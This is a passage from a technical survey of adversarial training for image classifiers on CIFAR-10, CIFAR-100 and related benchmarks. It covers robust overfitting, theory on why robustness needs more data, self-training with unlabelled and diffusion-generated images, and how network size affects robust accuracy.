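Their main example is a WideResNet that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes over the training set). They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on the test images rose to 56.8% under a ten-step PGD attack. It then fell for most of the remaining run and ended at 48.6%, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Clean test accuracy was 86.1% at the most robust point and 86.6% at the end, so tracking it would not have revealed the decline.

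The same thing happened on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

| Dataset | ε | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures are less certain than the others. When Rice and colleagues continued training a published network, its robust accuracy varied by several points from one epoch to the next.

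Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the curves smoother but did not stop the decline, and it reduced the best accuracy reached. Wider networks reached higher peaks but also declined afterward, so the problem is not simply that the network is too large. TRADES did not prevent the decline either.

Early stopping recovers nearly all of the lost robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best. For a small residual network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing the version that did best on the test set itself gave 53.3%.

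This simple change also removed most of the apparent advantage of newer methods. Early-stopped PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with 56.6% for Zhang and colleagues' TRADES with the same architecture and attack, although in both cases the researchers chose the stopping point on the test set. The two methods are also close under AutoAttack, where RobustBench lists a WRN-34-20 from Rice and colleagues at 53.42% and the TRADES WRN-34-10 at 53.08%.

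Early stopping preserves the peak robust accuracy but doesn't raise it. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and only more data clearly raised the peak. With 500,000 extra images, the small network reached 59.8% robust accuracy. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because accuracy fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch and this was the best test result. The average over the last five epochs was 52.9%, about the same as with early stopping alone.

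### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small for adversarial training. Their adversarially trained network classified about 87% of clean test images correctly. It resisted attacks on almost all of its training images but on only 47% of the test images. To find out whether a shortage of examples could cause such a gap by itself, they studied a problem simple enough to answer the question with a proof.

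In their model, an "image" is a list of d numbers, and there are two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each image is a fixed pattern θ*, with its sign set by the class, plus independent bell-curve noise in every entry:

$$x = y\,\theta^{*} + \sigma g, \qquad g\sim\mathcal{N}(0, I_d), \qquad \|\theta^{*}\|_2=\sqrt d$$

The length of θ* means that its entries have a typical size of 1, while σ sets the amount of noise. The learner has to estimate θ* from labelled examples. A natural way to do this is to multiply each training example by its label and average the results, which gives a list of weights w. The classifier then multiplies each entry of a new image by its weight, adds up the products, and returns the sign of the total.

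Schmidt and colleagues prove that one training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1% if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). To be robust to l-infinity changes of size ε ≤ 1/4, the same classifier needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. They also prove that no learning method can do much better, because any method given fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples has a robust error close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

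Suppose that d is 1,000,000, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, σ is 20 and ε is 0.25. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give exact formulas for a linear classifier's errors in this model:

$$\text{clean error}=Q\!\left(\frac{\theta^{*}\!\cdot w}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad \text{robust error}=Q\!\left(\frac{\theta^{*}\!\cdot w-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

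Q(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds z, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For a typical draw of the training examples, the formulas give:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 0% |
| 16 | over 99.99% | about 43% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | about 83% |
| 26 | over 99.99% | about 99% |

With a single training example, the weights are almost entirely noise, with an average absolute size of about 16. Each entry of a new image still adds 1 on average to the score for the right class, and the random errors partly cancel over a million entries, so the total nearly always has the right sign. The attacker's changes don't cancel, because they all lower the total. They subtract about 4 per entry (ε times 16), far more than the 1 that each entry adds on average. Averaging 26 examples shrinks the average size of the weights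 to about 3.2, so the attack subtracts only 0.8 per entry and the classifier is usually still right.

The gap grows with dimension because a classifier can tolerate more noise per entry when the image is larger. As d increases, σ can grow like d^(1/4) and one example is still enough to classify clean images. But the weights learned from that example grow at the same rate, and so does the damage an attacker can do at each entry. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights only by a factor of √n, so n has to grow like √d to offset this. For images with 100 times as many entries, a robust classifier needs about ten times as many examples.

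Schmidt and colleagues show that this is true of every learning method by considering the best estimate of θ* that the examples allow. When examples are few and noisy, every entry of this estimate is close to zero. If no entry exceeds ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from images of one class and add it to images of the other. Given the training examples, the two classes are then indistinguishable, so any classifier will be wrong half the time.

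This lower bound describes how the data requirement grows, but it is loose for particular numbers. In the example above, if θ* is drawn at random from a bell curve, the bound guarantees a robust error of at least about 29% with one training example, but with two the guaranteed minimum is close to zero. So although the averaging classifier needs 26 examples, a better method might need fewer.

### What changes with real images

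Photographs don't fit most of the model's assumptions. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, a class such as "dog" contains many different patterns, and no ordinary classifier learns CIFAR-10 from one example. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the noise in real images may also be smaller than in their model. The lower bound applies only to methods that must work for nearly every possible θ*. A method with some built-in knowledge of what images look like could do better on real ones, and convolutional networks already have a little of that knowledge.

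A second model in the same paper shows that the need for extra data depends on the type of data. Every entry in this model's data is +1 or −1, and noise flips some of the signs. Rounding each entry to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is enough for robustness as well as for ordinary accuracy. Adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples a network needed on MNIST, where digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

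The theorem shows that a shortage of data can make a classifier fragile, but experiments are needed to test whether this happens with photographs. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large subsets of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. This fits the theory, though house numbers are a simpler subject than the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

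### Using images without labels

Labelling hundreds of thousands of new images by hand is expensive. Carmon and colleagues noticed that most of what adversarial training needs doesn't depend on labels, since robustness mainly requires a prediction to stay the same near each natural image. An ordinary classifier is also already accurate enough to supply the missing labels, even though it isn't robust. They call the resulting method "robust self-training", and for CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

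1. Train a WRN-28-10 in the ordinary way on the 50,000 labelled images. Its clean test accuracy was 96.0%.
2. Train another classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh, "none of these". Use its scores to select 50,000 images per class from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures.
3. Label these 500,000 images with the network from the first step. Labels made in this way are called pseudo-labels.
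4. Train a new WRN-28-10 on both sets with the TRADES loss. Half of each batch comes from CIFAR-10 and half from the outside images, so each outside image counts a tenth as much as an original one.

Pseudo-labels can help even when many of them are wrong. In the two-class model, if a third are wrong, the average still points along θ* at a third of its full strength, because the wrong labels cancel half of the signal from the correct ones. Averaging over more examples then reduces the noise. Carmon and colleagues prove that the number of labelled examples needed for ordinary accuracy is also enough for robustness, given enough unlabelled ones. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as labelled training would need, but this factor doesn't grow with the dimension. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) independently reached a similar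 conclusion using the same model.

This network raised the CIFAR-10 record from 53.08%, the TRADES figure, to 59.53%. The two networks differ slightly in size, so the extra images may not explain the whole gain. The WRN-70-16 that held the record in 2020 allows a closer comparison, because RobustBench also lists a WRN-70-16 from the same paper trained without external images. With the extra images, robust accuracy was almost nine points higher (65.87% against 57.14%), and clean accuracy was about six points higher.

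When Carmon and colleagues trained on the same 550,000 images without attacking them, clean accuracy rose to 96.4% but robust accuracy was 0%. Extra images therefore improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

The other experiment used SVHN, where the extra images come with true labels. Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 75.3% with the 73,000 core training images, 86.0% after adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels, and 86.4% when those images had their true labels instead. Nearly all of the gain came from the extra images rather than their true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images gave.

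### Why external images were an awkward solution

Extra images were unusually easy to find for CIFAR-10, because the dataset is a hand-labelled subset of the Tiny Images collection. Researchers could find half a million similar images there. Few other datasets have such a source, and even in Tiny Images, most images belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

Selecting relevant images therefore matters. In Carmon and colleagues' two-class model, if only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant, self-training needs about four times as many in total as it would if all were relevant. Irrelevant images hurt real networks less, and these networks still improved noticeably when half of the added images were chosen at random from the collection. But the selection depends on another trained classifier, which anyone who wants to repeat the result has to copy.

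Taking extra training images from the collection that supplied the CIFAR-10 test images also risked leakage, because the collection could contain near-copies of the test images. A network trained on these copies would score too high on the test. Carmon and colleagues removed every image close to the test set, but each new selection from the collection would need the same check.

External images also made methods harder to compare. Carmon and colleagues' network and the one from *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* are both WRN-28-10s that used Tiny Images, but RobustBench lists them at 59.53% and 56.03%. The second group described its images as uncurated, but the training methods also differed, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the 3.5-point gap comes from better images. It is even harder to compare either network with one trained on only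 the original 50,000 images.

The collection's owners then withdrew it because it contained offensive images, as Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) note in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*.

Altering the existing training images, the obvious substitute for new ones, had done little for adversarial training beyond what random crops and flips achieved. Gowal and colleagues argue that an altered image stays too close to its original to fill the gaps between training examples. A generative model can produce as many images as training needs, and they are not copies of any one original. If the model learns only from the benchmark's own training set, researchers don't have to search an outside collection or check it for test images, and they all start from the same 50,000 pictures. Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% robust accuracy this way with a WRN-70-16, slightly more than a network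 of the same size had reached with external images.

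## How much robustness do generated images add on CIFAR?

A WRN-70-16 adversarially trained on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images reaches 57.14% robust accuracy. Adding external images raised this to 65.87%. With 50 million generated images instead and a longer run, the same network reaches 70.69%.

### From 50,000 images to millions

The method is Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training, with generated images in place of outside ones. Researchers first train a generative model and an ordinary classifier, which is accurate but not robust, on the 50,000 images. They then sample many images from the generative model. If the model is class-conditional, it takes a class as input, and that class becomes the image's label. If it is unconditional, the ordinary classifier labels each image.

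Researchers then filter the generated images, though some skip this step. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) drew 5 million images from an unconditional DDPM, scored each with a WRN-28-10 classifier with 95.68% clean accuracy, and kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images per class. This removes images that don't clearly look like any class, but it also reduces variety. The FID was 3.28 for the DDPM and 6.84 for the million images they kept.

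The last step is adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images. Gowal and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, \hat y)\Big]$$

where ŷ is the label from the ordinary classifier and α is the weight on real images. In practice α is the share of real images in each batch, and most runs use the TRADES loss for L. Rebuffi and colleagues tried many values with a WRN-28-10 and a million DDPM images, and settled on 0.3. A batch of 1,024 then has about 307 real images and 717 generated ones.

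In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced DDPM with a class-conditional EDM and kept the rest of the pipeline nearly the same. They used α = 0.3 with a million generated images and 0.2 with more. The value matters little in this range. With 5 million images, 0.2 beat 0.3 by 0.05 to 0.20 points in three comparisons.

Adding generated images does not by itself make training longer, because an "epoch" in these papers still means 50,000 training images processed, counting repeats. It changes how often the network trains on each image. In 400 epochs with α = 0.3 and a million generated images, the network trains on each real image about 120 times and each generated one about 14 times. In Wang and colleagues' longest WRN-70-16 run, with 2,000 epochs, α = 0.2 and 50 million generated images, it trains on each generated image fewer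 than two times on average.

### The gain with the network held fixed

The table combines results from Rebuffi, Gowal, Wang and their colleagues for two network sizes on CIFAR-10. CutMix augments the training data by pasting a rectangle from one training image into another.

| Added images | WRN-28-10, clean | WRN-28-10, robust | WRN-70-16, clean | WRN-70-16, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.32% | 54.44% | 85.29% | 57.14% |
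| None, with CutMix | 86.22% | 57.50% | 87.25% | 60.07% |
| 1 million DDPM | 85.97% | 60.73% | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| 1 million DDPM, with CutMix | 87.33% | 60.73% | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 500,000 external | 89.42% | 63.05% | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million DDPM | 87.50% | 63.38% | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 1 million EDM | 91.12% | 63.35% | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 50 million EDM | 92.27% | 67.17% | 93.25% | 70.69% |

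The total gain is 12.7 points for the smaller network and 13.6 for the larger. The smaller network improved slightly further, to 67.31%, when trained on 20 million EDM images for 2,400 epochs.

DDPM images matched external images on robust accuracy only when 100 million were used, and clean accuracy was still about two points lower. With CutMix and external images, the WRN-70-16 reached 66.56% robust accuracy, slightly above the best DDPM result. EDM images were the first generated images to clearly beat external ones on both robust and clean accuracy.

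The 64.20% figure for a million DDPM images includes CutMix, without which the same images give 63.58%. CutMix helps more when no images are added. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reached 60.07% with it, almost three points above the previous best result without added images. Earlier attempts to use such augmentation had failed, and this one worked because it also kept a running average of the weights. CutMix keeps robust accuracy from falling late in training, so the average combines many good versions of the network instead of mixing good ones with overfitted ones.

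Generated images also prevent that fall, which may be why adding CutMix to them helps little. With DDPM images, CutMix raised the WRN-70-16's score by 0.62 points and didn't change the WRN-28-10's. With a million EDM images, Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the WRN-28-10's score from 63.35% to 62.81%. None of the five augmentation methods they tried beat ordinary crops and flips.

### What else changed between the papers

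Almost all of the first gain, the 6.4-point rise from 57.14% to 63.58%, comes from the DDPM images rather than longer training. The 57.14% network trained for 200 epochs, and when Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs on the original images alone, it reached 57.17%.

The exact training recipe behind that rise is less certain. Rebuffi et al. and Gowal et al. report identical clean and robust scores for their networks trained with a million DDPM images, so these are presumably the same networks. But Rebuffi et al. describe training on filtered images for 800 epochs, while Gowal et al. describe using unfiltered images for 400 epochs.

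The next rise, from 63.58% to 66.10%, came with a hundred times as many generated images and a run of 2,000 epochs. At 50,000 images per epoch, that run processed 100 million images, so it could not have used all 100 million generated images unless it used no real ones.

The rise from 66.10% to 70.69% is the best comparison of the two generators at full scale. Both runs used a WRN-70-16, the TRADES loss, batches of 1,024 and 2,000 epochs. However, Wang and colleagues also changed how the images got their labels, and used label smoothing, which spreads a small part of the target probability equally over all the classes. In their tests on a WRN-28-10 with a million images, class-conditional generation gave 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 62.45% for unconditional generation, and label smoothing raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35%. If these effects were as large in the 2,000-epoch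 run, they would account for about a third of the 4.6-point rise.

The WRN-28-10 results show the benefit of better images more directly. Training on a million EDM images for 400 epochs gave 63.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 63.38% from 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. Clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher with the EDM images. Better images and labels thus made up for using a hundredth as many images and a fifth as many epochs.

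### How many images are enough?

Wang and colleagues varied the number of EDM images while holding the network (WRN-28-10), batch size (512) and training length (400 epochs) fixed. They measured robust accuracy both at the point in training that did best on held-out images and at the end:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best point | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
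| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by nine points without generated images and by almost nothing with 500,000. The best robust accuracy is also nine points higher with a million generated images than with none, so generated images improve robustness much more than early stopping can.

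Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau after that to the network being too small to use all the images. The length of training is another limit. A run of 400 epochs processes only 20 million images, counting repeats, and at most 16 million of those are generated. The network in the last row was therefore never trained on most of the 50 million images, and it was trained on no more distinct images than the network in the row above. Five repeats of one of their runs had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the differences among the largest sets could be mostly due to chance.

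Adding generated images raises robust accuracy more when training is longer. Going from 1 million to 5 million images added 0.7 points with 400 epochs. With 800 epochs and batches of 1,024, it added about 1.6 points, from 63.96% to 65.53%. Longer training also helps more when there are more generated images. With 20 million images and batches of 2,048, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best score from 54.57% to 53.13%.

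Twenty million images seem to be enough for the WRN-28-10 at these training lengths. At 1,600 epochs and a batch size of 2,048, it reached 67.14% with 20 million and 67.17% with 50 million. It is less clear whether the same holds for the WRN-70-16, because Wang and colleagues also trained that network longer each time they used a larger set.

Generating the images takes less compute than training on them. Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images in about 11 hours on four A100 GPUs. At that rate, 50 million images would take about 440 GPU-hours, while the 2,000-epoch WRN-70-16 run would take about 2,650 at their reported training speed.

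### Which generated images help?

Gowal and colleagues compared five sources of images, each trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The simplest was hardly a generative model at all. For each class, they measured the average of the training images and how their main features vary together, then drew random images from a bell curve with the same statistics. The results are coloured blurs. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which turns random codes into images. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Each source supplied a million images for a WRN-28-10, with the share of real images tuned separately:

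| Source | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added images | – | 54.44% |
| Random blurs | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Even the blurry images appear to help slightly, as long as at least half of each batch is real. The largest gain, 0.93 points, came with 80% real images. This is modest evidence, because the gain is a little more than twice the standard deviation among ten baseline runs (0.39) and is the best result from several mixtures. The gain from DDPM images is nearly seven times as large.

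FID is a good guide to which diffusion images will improve robustness. When Wang and colleagues generated a million images with only five denoising steps, the FID was 35.54 and the WRN-28-10 reached 57.78% robust accuracy. Ten steps gave an FID of 2.48 and 62.81% accuracy, and twenty gave 1.82 and 63.35%. Forty steps took twice as long as twenty and gave a slightly worse FID (1.88) and accuracy (63.03%). Scaling laws for adversarial training also include FID.

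FID is a less reliable guide to robustness gains across different kinds of generator. StyleGAN2 has a better (lower) FID than DDPM, but its images add 3.7 points to the baseline, compared with 6.3 for DDPM's. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, found larger mismatches. For each of seven generators, they trained a small residual network, ResNet-18, solely on a million generated images, then tested it on real ones. Images from a GAN with an FID of 12.96 gave 43.5% robust accuracy, while those from another GAN with an FID of 4.61 gave 32.4%.

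### A bound linking generated and real images

Sehwag and colleagues prove a result about when robustness on generated images carries over to real ones. They measure the robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D by the average distance from an image to the nearest point that h gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

If D̃ is the distribution of generated images, and the classes are equally common in both, then for every classifier

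$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible average distance between paired images when each pair has a real and a generated image of the same class.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let x be a real image of a horse, x̃ its generated partner, and x′ the nearest point to x̃ that the classifier does not call a horse. Then x′ is also an error for x, and its distance from x is at most the distance from x to x̃ plus the distance from x̃ to x′. Averaging over all pairs shows that robustness on real images can exceed robustness on generated ones by at most the average distance between partners. Swapping the roles of x and x̃ shows that robustness on generated images can exceed robustness on real ones by at most the same amount. So if a classifier withstood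 changes of 12/255 on average for generated images, and the distance between the distributions were 3/255, it would withstand at least 9/255 on average for real ones.

According to the bound, a classifier trained on generated images can lose robustness because it overfits to the particular images it saw and because generated images differ from real ones. Generating more images reduces the loss from overfitting, but only a better generator reduces the loss from the difference between generated and real images.

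An experiment by Gowal and colleagues shows how large the second loss can be. They trained WRN-28-10s on a million generated images and no real ones, then compared the networks' robust accuracy on new generated images and on the CIFAR-10 test set. The gap was 5.74 points with DDPM images and 51.61 points with BigGAN images, so the BigGAN-trained network was very robust on generated images but not on real ones. Gowal and colleagues suggest that BigGAN images are too alike and therefore too easy.

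The bound is of little use as a numerical guarantee for photographs, because the distance is hard to estimate from samples and the result concerns average distances, not the share of images that are safe at 8/255. Sehwag and colleagues therefore use a measurable substitute called ARC. They train a network, the discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker alters both within a limit ε. If the two distributions are close, even a small ε makes them indistinguishable. ARC is the area between the discriminator's accuracy curve and the 50% line as ε grows, and it is at most a quarter of the conditional Wasserstein distance.

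Without the attack, even a four-layer network could tell every generator's images from real ones with nearly 100% accuracy. An attack with a very small ε made DDPM images almost impossible to distinguish from real ones. DDPM's ARC was 0.06, compared with 0.32 for StyleGAN and 1.55 for the worst GAN. Ranking all seven generators by ARC, but not by FID, gave the same order as ranking them by the robust accuracy of the networks trained on their images. This result is promising, but the sample is small and includes only one diffusion model.

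Sehwag and colleagues also used the same discriminator to select individual images. Keeping those it was least able to distinguish from real ones raised robust accuracy by between 0.2 and 0.5 points on average compared with a random selection. Changing the generator can raise it far more. Wang and colleagues likewise kept only the top-scoring 20% of images when they needed a million, but used every image in their larger sets. They consider it inefficient to need millions of images for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

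### How can a generator trained on the same images help?

The generator is trained only on the classifier's 50,000 training images. Its output depends on those images, its design and random numbers, so it cannot contain new observations of horses or trucks. Any benefit has to come from making better use of the original images. There are several possible explanations, and the experiments can test some of them.

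One possible explanation for the gain from generated images is that any unfamiliar input would stop the network from memorising its training set. The random blurs test this, and they add less than one point, which suggests that it explains only a small part of the gain. CutMix, which also makes memorising harder, adds about three points.

Another possibility is that the generator mostly returns slightly altered training images. To check, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each generator, 10,000 from the training set and the 10,000 test images, and found the nearest neighbour of each generated image in the features of a pre-trained network. For DDPM, the neighbour was a training image 29.29% of the time, a test image 29.17% of the time and another generated image otherwise. For mixup, which blends two training images, it was a training image 90.34% of the time and a test image 3.91%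 of the time.

If DDPM had copied its training images wholesale, about a fifth of the copies would have had their originals in the sample, making the training share much larger than the test share. The method could miss a small amount of copying, and its results depend on the choice of features. With features from a different network, the training share was 31.20% and the test share was 26.39%, so DDPM images may be somewhat closer to the training set than new photographs would be.

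The gain might also come from the labels, which carry what the ordinary classifier has learned. Gowal and colleagues therefore labelled DDPM images with a much worse classifier (74.47% clean accuracy). The WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% with the usual labels and 54.44% with no generated images, so more than half of the gain remained with the less accurate labels.

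The best explanation is that the generator supplies many different, plausible images between and around the originals, and adversarial training needs a large number of these. Sehwag and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 53.1% when trained on a million DDPM images alone, compared with 48.7% on the 50,000 real ones. The advantage came from having twenty times as many images, not from each generated image being better than a real one. Wang and colleagues also found that robustness depended on the number of images.

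A diffusion model's design may help it fill the gaps between the original images by supplying some of the knowledge about images that Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound leaves out. To remove noise at many different strengths, the model has to learn how the parts of a picture fit together. This explanation is an inference from the results, because none of these experiments separates the effect of the generator's design from everything else that makes its images good.

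Results on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, suggest that the gain depends heavily on the generator's training data. A WRN-28-10 trained without generated images reached 21.56% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues raised this to 23.40% by adding a million images from an EDM trained only on the TinyImageNet training set. With an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, which contains TinyImageNet, robust accuracy was 31.30%. The second EDM was trained on far more real photographs, so using its images is closer to using external data. A generator trained only on the benchmark's own images can therefore add little robustness on a harder dataset, even though it can add a lot on CIFAR-10.

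The size of the classifier matters too. Gowal and colleagues show that a classifier of unlimited capacity would not need a perfect generator, as long as the labels were accurate, every realistic image had some chance of appearing, and the generator did not produce adversarial examples that would carry the wrong label. A smaller network cannot fit everything, so it needs training images that resemble the ones it will have to classify.

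One experiment used BigGAN images in place of real ones. Classifiers were trained on a mixture of 99% random blurs and 1% BigGAN images, then tested on new BigGAN images. When that 1% covered all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than a ResNet-18. Large networks thus gained much more than small ones from the few realistic images in a poor mixture.

### CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, adding a million images generated by DDPM and using CutMix raised the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy from 30.03% to 34.64%, and 50 million EDM images raised it to 42.67%. Clean accuracy rose from 60.86% to 63.56% and then to 75.22%. The best earlier network trained with external images had a robust accuracy of 36.88%.

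The better generator, EDM, helped more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues list earlier WRN-70-16s trained with a million DDPM images, using the same batch size and number of epochs (400) as their own networks trained with a million EDM images. The EDM networks were 1.8 points more robust on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 points on CIFAR-100, though other details of training may have differed. Images from the CIFAR-100 EDM had an FID of 2.09, compared with 5.58 for DDPM.

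Wrong labels are probably part of the reason. An ordinary WRN-28-10 correctly classifies about 96% of CIFAR-10 test images but only about 80% of CIFAR-100 test images. When such a network labels the generated images, many of the CIFAR-100 labels are likely to be wrong. A class-conditional generator avoids this labeling step, although it can still produce images that don't match their class.

Even so, the best of these CIFAR-100 networks is 28 points less robust than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Its clean accuracy is already 18 points lower, and the attack widens the gap. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network still correctly classifies about 76% of the images it gets right when they are clean, compared with only 57% for the CIFAR-100 network.

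CIFAR-100 has 500 real images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so both the generator and the classifier have fewer examples of each class to learn from. It also has 99 wrong classes an attacker can target, some very similar to the right one. These experiments do not show how much each difference contributes.

### Robustness with a proof

Generated images also raise robustness that researchers can prove, which rules out the possibility that they only make attacks fail. Sehwag and colleagues used randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a large enough margin, no change below a certain size can alter the result. (The guarantee is statistical, with a small chance of error, because it relies on a sample of noisy copies.)

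This kind of guarantee covers every change up to a given Euclidean length. Sehwag and colleagues set that length at 110/255, which covers roughly every l-infinity change of 2/255 on a CIFAR image, a quarter of the 8/255 used in the CIFAR-10 ranking. Their CIFAR-10 baseline had a certified accuracy of 58.6%, meaning that share of test images was classified correctly with a guarantee. Adding 500,000 external images raised it to 63.8%, and adding 10 million generated images raised it to 66.2% with a WRN-28-10. A ResNet-18 with generated images reached 64.6%, also higher than with external images.

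## How much do network size, network design and the loss add?

On the same training images, replacing a WRN-28-10 with a WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points. Adding 50 million EDM images raises it by about 13 points for either network. A better network design or loss can raise it as much as the larger network does when training uses only the 50,000 original images, but with extra images, most changes to the design or loss add less than a point.

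### Size with the training images held fixed

This table compares networks of different sizes trained on the same images. Most of the scores are in the RobustBench rankings. The ResNet-18 is a variant called PreActResNet-18.

| Benchmark and added images | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | WRN-106-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | – | 54.44% | 57.14% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 1 million DDPM, with CutMix | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% | 64.58% |
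| CIFAR-10, 100 million DDPM | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 50 million EDM | – | 67.17% | 70.69% | – |
| CIFAR-100, 1 million DDPM, with CutMix | 28.50% | 32.06% | 34.64% | – |
| CIFAR-100, 50 million EDM | – | 38.83% | 42.67% | – |

Going from the WRN-28-10, with 36 million parameters, to the WRN-70-16, with 267 million, adds 2.70 points without extra images and 2.72 points with 100 million extra images, so the benefit of size barely changes. In the ranking, a WRN-34-20 trained on the original images alone reaches 56.82%, only 0.32 points less than the WRN-70-16. This small gap doesn't show that size hardly helps without extra images, because the WRN-34-20 is already a large network, with 186 million parameters.

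A more controlled experiment gave the same result. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained twelve sizes of WideResNet with one recipe, with and without 500,000 external images. The largest network, a WRN-46-20, had a robust accuracy 2.44 points higher than the smallest, a WRN-28-10, without the external images and 2.73 points higher with them. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point across ten repeats of the smallest network, so chance could easily explain the difference between the two gains.

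Network size may add more when the set of good images is very large. With 50 million EDM images, the WRN-70-16 is 3.52 points ahead of the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and 3.84 ahead on CIFAR-100, but the larger CIFAR-10 network also trained for longer (2,000 epochs against 1,600). The comparison with a million images is also confounded, because CutMix helped the WRN-70-16 but not the WRN-28-10. Without CutMix, the gap there is 2.85 points.

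Returns diminish as networks grow. Moving from the ResNet-18 to the WRN-28-10 adds four to five points on CIFAR-10, while extending the WRN-70-16 to 106 layers adds 0.38 points, equal to 38 test images.

The gain from a larger network seems to depend more on the training recipe than on the amount of data. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained the same two WideResNets for 100 epochs with the TRADES loss and without averaging the weights. The WRN-28-10 reached 51.66% and the WRN-70-16 reached 52.80%, a gain of only 1.14 points.

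### Why capacity helps, and how width can hurt

Mądry and colleagues argued that a small network cannot form a decision boundary complex enough to be robust. In practice, too little capacity shows most clearly in poor accuracy on clean images. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, shrank a network from 68 million parameters to one million. Clean accuracy fell from 88.12% to 80.61%, while robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell less, from 55.35% to 50.90%.

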